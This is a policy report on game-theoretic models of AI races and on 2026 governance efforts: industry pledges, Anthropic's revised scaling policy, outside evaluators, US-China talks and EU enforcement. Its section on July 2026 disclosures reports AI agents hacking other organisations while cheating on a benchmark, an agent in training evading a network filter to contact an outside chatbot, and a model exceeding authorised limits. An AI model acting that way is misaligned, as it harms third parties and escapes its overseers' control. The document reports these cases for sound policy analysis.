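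The race becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about their own and each other's skills. With two teams at an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when skills are unknown, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and about 42 percent when both teams know both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while one with a wide lead can keep them. A disclosure rule could therefore do harm if it revealed to developers how close their rivals were. Reporting how a model failed should carry less of that risk than reporting what it can do.

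When enmity is 1, a team has nothing to lose by risking a disaster, because losing the race would be just as bad. The model does not allow a disaster to be worse than losing at this level of enmity. This assumption makes racing more likely in the model, much as a low p does in the two-state example.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, modeling each state's payoff as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so states cut safety to the minimum. But the payoff has no term for disaster, so the result is effectively the two-state example with p set to zero. The paper justifies leaving disaster out on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a prospective one. Some governments may well think this way, but the model can't be evidence that they do, because it assumes it.

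Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examined races between states that can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, the state behind waits until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the state behind deploys without waiting because that is its best chance of winning.

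Stafford and his co-authors also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster, because making a technology safer can lead states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. In the two-state example, suppose research lowers p from 0.25 to 0.15. At 0.25, two states that trust each other are both careful. At 0.15, racing alone yields a payoff of 4.5, so both race, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 15 percent.

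### Models in which states would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks) is a trust dilemma, their term for an assurance game. They start by assuming, as people who want the United States to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put survival first. They argue that under these assumptions, a race is dangerous in three ways.

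A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a great power's military would also be an existential threat if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions. The danger of an attack by a rival is the most specific to a race between states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

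In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Holding back is then the better choice if a state is more than about 11 percent sure the other will too, compared with 58 percent in the two-state example at p = 0.3. That is why they think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. The threshold is low because 10 is so much larger than the other payoffs, so anyone who doubts that mutual restraint is worth that much more will also doubt that weak verification is enough.

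They also think a superintelligence project would be unusually easy to check. With current methods it would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and inspectors would not have to examine the AI systems already used in the economy and the armed forces. They do not expect arms control to succeed for AI in general, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a limit on the largest training projects than for rules on ordinary models. They concede that training would be harder to check if it were spread over many sites or used more efficient methods.

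The third danger is a weaker reason for restraint than the other two. Voters would lose if a small group took control of their country, but a leader who expected to belong to that group might not see the takeover as a loss.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a disaster must be to turn the race into an assurance game. The threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be relative to how good winning would be, and not on how bad losing would be. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough.

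The worse losing is, the more each state must trust the other before it holds back. Suppose winning is worth 1 and disaster −19, so a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone once the chance of disaster exceeds 5 percent, and suppose the actual chance is 10 percent. If losing is worth −1, a state must be about 47 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. If losing is worth −5, it must be about 73 percent sure. Fear of losing can therefore keep both states racing even in an assurance game, where each would hold back if it were sure the other would.

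The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that states could face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a coordination game. Let A be the value of being first to build AI that can replace people at most tasks, B the value of being second, and x the chance that a cautious state still beats a racing one. A state that races against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. The states face a Prisoner's Dilemma if the shared harm from a risky race is less than that gain, and a coordination game if it is more. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

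Abraham and her co-authors also consider states that choose again each round until somebody succeeds. Fear of later retaliation can then hold them back, as in other repeated dealings. But the game ends when the technology arrives. If both states think it is close, they expect few rounds in which to punish each other, so the threat is weaker.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe a third possibility using a model of two companies. They think the model might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities outrun safety research. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced and by 5 percent if they kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off pacing if racing carried a yearly risk of disaster above 5 percent.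 At low risk, only racing is stable, and in a middle range both racing and pacing are. At high risk, only pacing is stable, and it needs no outside enforcement. The companies in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, so they would have more reason to pace if they also cared about the rest of society.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder, while Armstrong and his co-authors found that information makes racing more dangerous. Both results can be right because the models differ in timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once and cannot respond to what they later see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that races ahead provokes a response unless it can hide its progress long enough to build a large lead. Disclosure should therefore help most where rivals can respond to it.

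In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for two states to prefer a moratorium to racing. Based on surveys of researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race, their formulas imply that each would pause if the other did, provided that losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Each would pause alone only if it were at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, whether they pause depends on whether each trusts the other to do so.

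An uneven race is harder to stop. Suppose one state is so far ahead that it would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. If losing control is 2.5 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, regardless of what the other does. This fits the finding that a state slightly behind is tempted to gamble. The leader may have to offer the laggard something to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

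Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but little evidence of what a government would give up because of it. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

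Even a state that is sure of the danger may race because it overestimates what it would gain by winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question in *Against racing to AGI* whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. In the two-state example, if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 6, the Prisoner's Dilemma would end once the risk reached 11 percent rather than 20 percent.

### When states disagree about the danger

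Most of these models assume that both sides estimate the risk equally, but real governments have different advisers, experience of accidents and hopes for AI. Suppose state A puts p at 0.3 and state B puts it at 0.1. B expects 5 from racing while A is careful and 4 if both are careful, so it races. A would be careful if B were, but because B races, A expects −1.2 from care and 0.2 from racing, so it races too. Both then expect less than the 4 each would expect if both were careful.

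This cause of non-compliance is separate from poverty or confusion about the rules. B understands the standard and has the means to follow it, but thinks the danger it guards against is mostly imaginary. B might also sign willingly, since it prefers mutual care to a mutual race, and then break the agreement once A had slowed down. A's inspectors might catch B, but that would not change B's mind about the risk. A would have to persuade B that p is above 0.2, or reduce B's payoff from cheating by a little more than 1.

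Merely suspecting a disagreement can have the same effect. Suppose both states put p at 0.3, but A thinks there is an even chance that B puts it at 0.1. A can then be at most 50 percent sure that B will take care, which is less than the 58 percent it needs, so A races even though B shares its estimate of p.

Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint is vulnerable because it assumes that states are well informed. In their example, a United States concerned with survival would build superintelligence if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China would build one if the United States held back. Abraham and her co-authors state openly that both countries in their model perceive the same risks, and they recommend sharing information so that real states do too. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to later work.

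Estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ, even among people building AI. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put it at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero". People also disagree about how much is at stake. A reader of the post objected that a leader might value winning far more than the author assumed if advanced AI could save him from dying of old age.

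A shared test method may help with this problem even though it is only a coordination standard. If both governments run the same test and believe the result, their estimates of p should move closer together. But agreement does not guarantee care, because two states that agreed on a p of 0.1 would both race, and more confidently than before.

### When the harm stays at home

If a disaster hurts only the state whose racing caused it, a careful state gets 0 when the other races, and two racing states still get 2 − 6p each. As before, a state prefers care above p = 0.2 if the other is careful. Above p = 1/3 it prefers care whatever the other does, because racing alongside a rival is then worth less than 0. At p = 0.4, for example, it is worth −0.4. If the disaster were shared, a state facing a racing rival at p = 0.4 would race too, because care would give it −1.6.

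Governments may therefore need little pressure to test the AI that runs their own power grids, if they think it could fail. A foreign model that floods them with malicious software is a harder case, because their own caution does not protect them from it.

A second racer can have a similar effect if it adds its own chance of disaster to the first racer's. In the two-state example, suppose each racing state independently causes a shared disaster with probability p. If p is above one third, a state again does better by being careful even when the other races, because racing too would make disaster noticeably more likely. The LessWrong post's author noted the same possibility in replies to readers. Armstrong and his co-authors rule it out by assuming that only the winner's precautions matter.

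A state may neglect safety even when the harm would fall on itself. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earned a player more in every round, whatever the rival did, while the risk fell on the player who took it and built up over time. Two players who were always safe could each expect a total payoff of 59. Two who were always unsafe could each expect 68, reduced by the chance that the accumulated risk destroyed everything. Mutual safety was worth more once that chance exceeded about 13 percent, but unsafe development still earned more in each round. A government that sees this quarter's growth more clearly than the next decade's accidents is in much the same position.

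### When care brings trust or customers

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) name five conditions under which AI developers can cooperate on safety: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. All but high trust correspond to payoffs in the two-state example. Shared upside raises the payoff when both states are careful, low exposure reduces the loss from being careful alone, low advantage reduces the gain from racing alone, and shared downside lowers the payoff when both race. At p = 0.3, changing any one of these payoffs by 0.5 in the direction described lowers the confidence a state needs from 58 percent to about 48 percent.

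An adopter could gain in this way if foreign hospitals and banks preferred models from countries with a reputation for care. Suppose that preference is worth t to a careful state, whatever its rival does. If t is 1, the game stops being a Prisoner's Dilemma at p = 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the confidence needed at p = 0.3 drops to 17 percent. If t is 2, being careful is better at any risk above zero, so even the state that put p at 0.1 would be careful.

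The reward for adopting a safety standard would have to match what the state has at stake. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's choice once its survival is in question, and export sales probably could not either. Customers are more likely to influence routine testing, incident disclosure and the security of model weights, whose costs are closer to what a careful developer could earn.

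Buyers could also reward speed. If customers left a careful state for whoever released the newest model first, lowering the careful state's payoff by 1, a state would gain by racing alone as long as p was below 0.3. A reputation for care is valuable only if buyers can tell a careful developer from one that merely claims to be, and a certificate would have to make that possible.

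## How AI developers and governments have treated shared formats and costly commitments

In November 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for the messages that an AI application exchanges with an outside tool, such as a calendar or a database. Within about a year, several of the largest AI companies had adopted it, even though they compete hard for customers.

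Without a shared protocol, developers need a separate connector for every pairing of application and tool, so ten applications and 200 tools would need 2,000 connectors. If each application and tool instead supports one protocol, developers need only 210 implementations. A toolmaker who adds support can reach every application that uses the protocol, and each new tool gives application makers more reason to adopt the protocol. This is the same network benefit as in the example of ten states exchanging accident data.

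ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Visual Studio Code among the products that had built in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so Anthropic's direct competitors had adopted it. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (December 2025) reports more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that make tools available through the protocol. That is the company's own count, and it does not measure how heavily people use the servers.

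On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the nonprofit Linux Foundation, which looks after shared software. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a shared format for giving instructions to coding agents. Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) reports that 40,000 open-source projects were using it.

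The transfer helped with the familiar problem of who controls a coordination standard. Google might hesitate to build its products around a format that a rival could change to suit itself. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and five other companies each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. Krasner would have expected the companies to want a say in the rules.

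MCP does little for safety by itself. It specifies how a model sends requests to a tool, but not whether the model should have that tool or whether a request is wise. The common format may make requests easier for a company to log and inspect, but it also makes it easier to connect a model to more systems that it could damage. MCP's spread is good evidence that rivals will share a format that helps their sales, but it provides very little evidence that they would accept a rule that delays a product.

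### Scores on the 2023 pledges

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

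Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text of the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

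The companies did best where publicity helped them. The table gives the number that satisfied some of the indicators.

| Indicator | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

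Wang and colleagues attribute the full score for reporting capabilities to market forces, since describing what a model can do also advertises it. A company gains much less by telling officials about a danger that nobody else has noticed.

The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-generated images and sound. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no models that generate images or sound, and many of those met the indicators automatically. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, and many of them used Content Credentials, a shared industry format.

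Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their summary and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be closer, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 21 percent.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good security but keep the details private so that thieves cannot use them, and some of the 16 hardly develop models. The scores therefore fit the expectation that companies will underinvest in protecting weights, but they do not confirm it. They also do not show how much the pledges changed company practices. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early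 signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

In 2024, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. Wang and colleagues report that she too found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's own policy, first published in September 2023, went further than the White House pledges. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

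Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

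Some promises in the new policy depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. This fits the finding of Armstrong and his co-authors that a developer far ahead of its rivals can keep its precautions.

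If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match their precautions and delay its own models until it has done so. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has the form of an assurance game. The promise applies only if Anthropic is very confident that the others are careful, and one careless competitor releases the company from it. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether this condition holds and will have to use its best judgement.

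Anthropic divided its security measures in a similar way. It will keep its current protections for model weights whatever others do, but it now treats protection against state-backed thieves only as a recommendation for the whole industry. The state in the earlier example of securing weights made much the same division.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. From its second version, the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

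Williams and Freund also describe how the old policy discouraged candour. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. Health officials who are slow to confirm an outbreak have a similar motive. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a finding of high risk does not oblige it to stop. It may therefore report more frankly, but Williams and Freund expect such a report to alarm the public less than a pause would. They also worry that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

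In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. That is a freedom every company has.

The revision could have come from a company that would be careful if its rivals were. It could also have come from one that would gain by racing whatever its rivals did, and would like a promise whose condition may never be met. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. Its conduct would show which kind of company it is only if its competitors became careful and keeping the promise meant losing months of sales.

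### Two disclosures in July 2026

AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during security tests in 2026. The two cases became public in different ways. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

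The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, alongside an investigation by the safety group Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. METR is now investigating these incidents too.

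Under the decision rule for reporting outbreaks, OpenAI had little to gain from silence because its victim had already spoken publicly. No victim had publicly named Anthropic, but the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention to such tests, so a company that kept quiet afterwards was more likely to be exposed.

The consequences so far have been mostly investigations. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is examining the whole industry, and Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. If regulators investigate every developer, a developer gains little by coming forward early.

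### Pauses and matching pledges

Both companies also slowed some of their own work. According to Axios, OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, meant to prepare its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

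OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

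None of these companies waited for a rival to pause first, which counts against the view that developers face a Prisoner's Dilemma over every precaution. But self-protection explains the pauses well. A developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's network can face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has reason to be careful even if its rivals are not, just as a country has reason to prevent a disaster that would stay within its borders. Self-protection would not explain a pause to prevent a harm that fell mostly on strangers and that nobody could trace to the developer.

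The pledges of September 2026 are a better test of conditional cooperation, because one company responded to another. On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models. As a first step, he promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, welcomed the promises in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

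In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments. The company took 33 days to begin giving this access. It is also paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. Tom's Guide mentions an open letter from a group of evaluators who think that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

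OpenAI took 65 days to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it did on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised.

Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, partly to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

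Contact with evaluators had already caused a dispute at OpenAI. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

OpenAI matched Anthropic's pledge in words within a day, but the access it first arranged was narrower. If OpenAI were cooperating on condition that Anthropic did, it would probably match the substance too, though it calls this a first phase and may widen the access. Public pressure explains the speed of the promise at least as well as conditional cooperation does. Both companies had recently admitted to break-ins, and CNBC reports that Amodei wrote his essay after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology.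 The pledge was also the least demanding part of what he proposed. Anthropic did not promise to slow down alone, so OpenAI had no such promise to match.

### The White House Accord

Companies are only a partial guide to how states would behave. A company can lose lawsuits or customers, and its government could force it and its domestic rivals to follow a common rule. No government can force the United States and China to follow the same rule, and a state must also consider its military position. Cooperation among American developers may therefore be easier than cooperation between the two countries.

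The American government has so far preferred voluntary rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems far beyond human ability. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

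Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, whereas the European Union's AI Act is binding law.

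According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards but did not agree on a common auditor or test method. They postponed the part they had the strongest incentive to coordinate on. Until they settle it, each company can choose its own evaluator and test, and outsiders will struggle to compare the results. Reports to a company's board also leave the public no more able to check the promises than it was after 2023. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish what they did to meet each commitment, for example after six months.

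*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the Accord with Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of advanced models before release. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

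Four days before the Accord, the White House announced an agreement with China to hold talks on AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue in the American version and the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in the Chinese one. Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

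Before a summit in Shenzhen that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his aims for the dialogue included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Shared testing practice could help both countries and might bring their estimates of the danger closer together. Neither has to give up a model or a military project to take part. Warning the other country about an incident is riskier, because it could reveal how a secret system works or how badly its makers control it. The channel makes such a warning quicker to send, but each government will still have to decide whether to do so.

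After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or that he approves a machine's list in a few seconds. Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. Around the same time, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

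## Proposals for making AI safety rules worth following

Other governments want international rules for AI. In September 2026 twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, issued a joint statement at the United Nations. They proposed exploring an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when AI reaches certain capabilities (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada also wants a global technology stability board, modelled on a body that monitors the financial system. When reporters asked in December whether the board would definitely exist, the Canadian AI minister did not answer directly (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*).

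A new institution would still have to give states a reason to follow costly rules. Proposals for doing so rely on trade penalties, inspections, equipment that is easy to check, or rewards.

### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. A first group of states would agree on minimum standards and how to check whether each country's regulation meets them. Certified states would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries specialised chips. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say they think a few major players could start the scheme and the trade rules would draw in other states.

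The plan resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in CFCs with non-members. That ban could work because non-members stood to lose valuable trade, while cheap substitutes kept down the cost of joining. Joining might be similarly easy under an AI standard that mostly required testing, but probably not under one that slowed a military programme. The proposal does not cover systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes.

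Certifying a whole country gives each of its developers a reason to press the government for better supervision, as the FAA's downgrade of Mexico did for airlines. But the certificate would mainly show that the country had suitable laws and a regulator. In ICAO's audits, states do much better at passing aviation laws than at correcting safety problems. A government could likewise earn its AI certificate without ever blocking a release.

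An import ban is also harder to apply to AI than to CFCs. A laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Governments could limit the ban to products that run a model themselves, which would be easier to enforce but would block fewer of an uncertified country's exports.

### The European Union's power over its market

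The EU can already bar a model from its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk), it may ask a developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also make a developer's own promises binding.

By late November the Commission had only asked questions. In August its AI Office wrote to developers about security, outside testing and monitoring. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents their models had caused and which had affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging EU leaders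 to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

The law may not cover the break-ins that prompted the questions, because the agents committed them during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act against a model on sale but has little power over the same model in the laboratory.

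The threat of exclusion also has to be believable. Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year in Europe and a safeguard would cost it $3 billion. Refusing the safeguard is more profitable unless the developer thinks exclusion is at least 25 percent likely. The developer might doubt the threat because removing a popular model would inconvenience European businesses and the United States might retaliate. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A developer that expected Brussels to back down might put the chance of exclusion at 10 percent and refuse.

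The government of a developer's home country can act much faster. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that, to comply, the company had to turn both models off for every customer. A home government could enforce almost any standard on its own companies this way, but it has less reason to do so when the harm would fall abroad.

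### Inspections that make care conditional

If states are willing to be careful as long as their rivals are, they could agree on a limit, admit inspectors, and release each other from the agreement if one of them breaks it. The 1972 missile defence treaty worked partly in this way. In 1983, American satellites spotted the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk while it was under construction. The United States had time to respond because a large radar takes years to build and is hard to hide.

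To check compliance with a limit on training, inspectors would need to know where the large data centres are, how many chips they hold and how much electricity they use. They would also need records of what the chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. If the rule required testing before release, inspectors would have to confirm that the company released the same model it tested. A digital fingerprint of the weights could show that, but inspectors would also need to see the results of tests that went badly.

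The EU has taken some steps in this direction. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how developers must give the Commission technical access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts. According to the open letter, however, the most demanding duties still rely on what developers declare about themselves. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to check their computing use and test results. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. In those cases, an inspector who relied on the company's records would miss the same activity.

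In the two-state example, inspections could deter cheating even if they missed most breaches. When racing carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, a state gets a payoff of 4 if both are careful, 5 if it races alone and 1.4 if both race. If inspectors discover a breach early enough for the other state to start racing before the cheat has gained a lead, the cheat gets 1.4 instead of 5. Once inspectors succeed in more than about 28 percent of cases, the cheat's expected payoff falls below the 4 it would get if both states were careful.

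Inspections also protect a state that fears being cheated. With a 30 percent chance of disaster, each state had to be 58 percent sure that the other would be careful. If inspectors catch half of all breaches in time, each state needs to be only about 23 percent sure.

How often inspectors must visit depends on how quickly a state can gain a lead by cheating. If secret training takes 90 days to produce a lead, and states cannot predict the visits, one visit about every 320 days gives inspectors the 28 percent chance they need of catching it in time. If training takes 45 days, they must visit about every 160 days. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a breach. If they recognised only half of breaches, they would have to visit twice as often.

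Detection deters cheating only if the other state can respond. A state far behind might learn of a breach immediately and still be unable to catch up. Inspections could also make a race worse by showing each state how close its rival is, as in Armstrong et al.'s model. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a state has kept to the limit.

### Equipment and fixed procedures

The tanker equipment rule worked partly because violations were easy to see and hard to commit without outside help. The closest AI equivalent may be a rule on chips. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so they could do some of the checking that classification societies did for ships. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei supports an American proposal for closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad.

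A tracked chip can train a dangerous model as easily as a harmless one, whereas a segregated ballast tank directly prevents pollution. Tracking therefore helps enforce a limit on computing without making any model safer.

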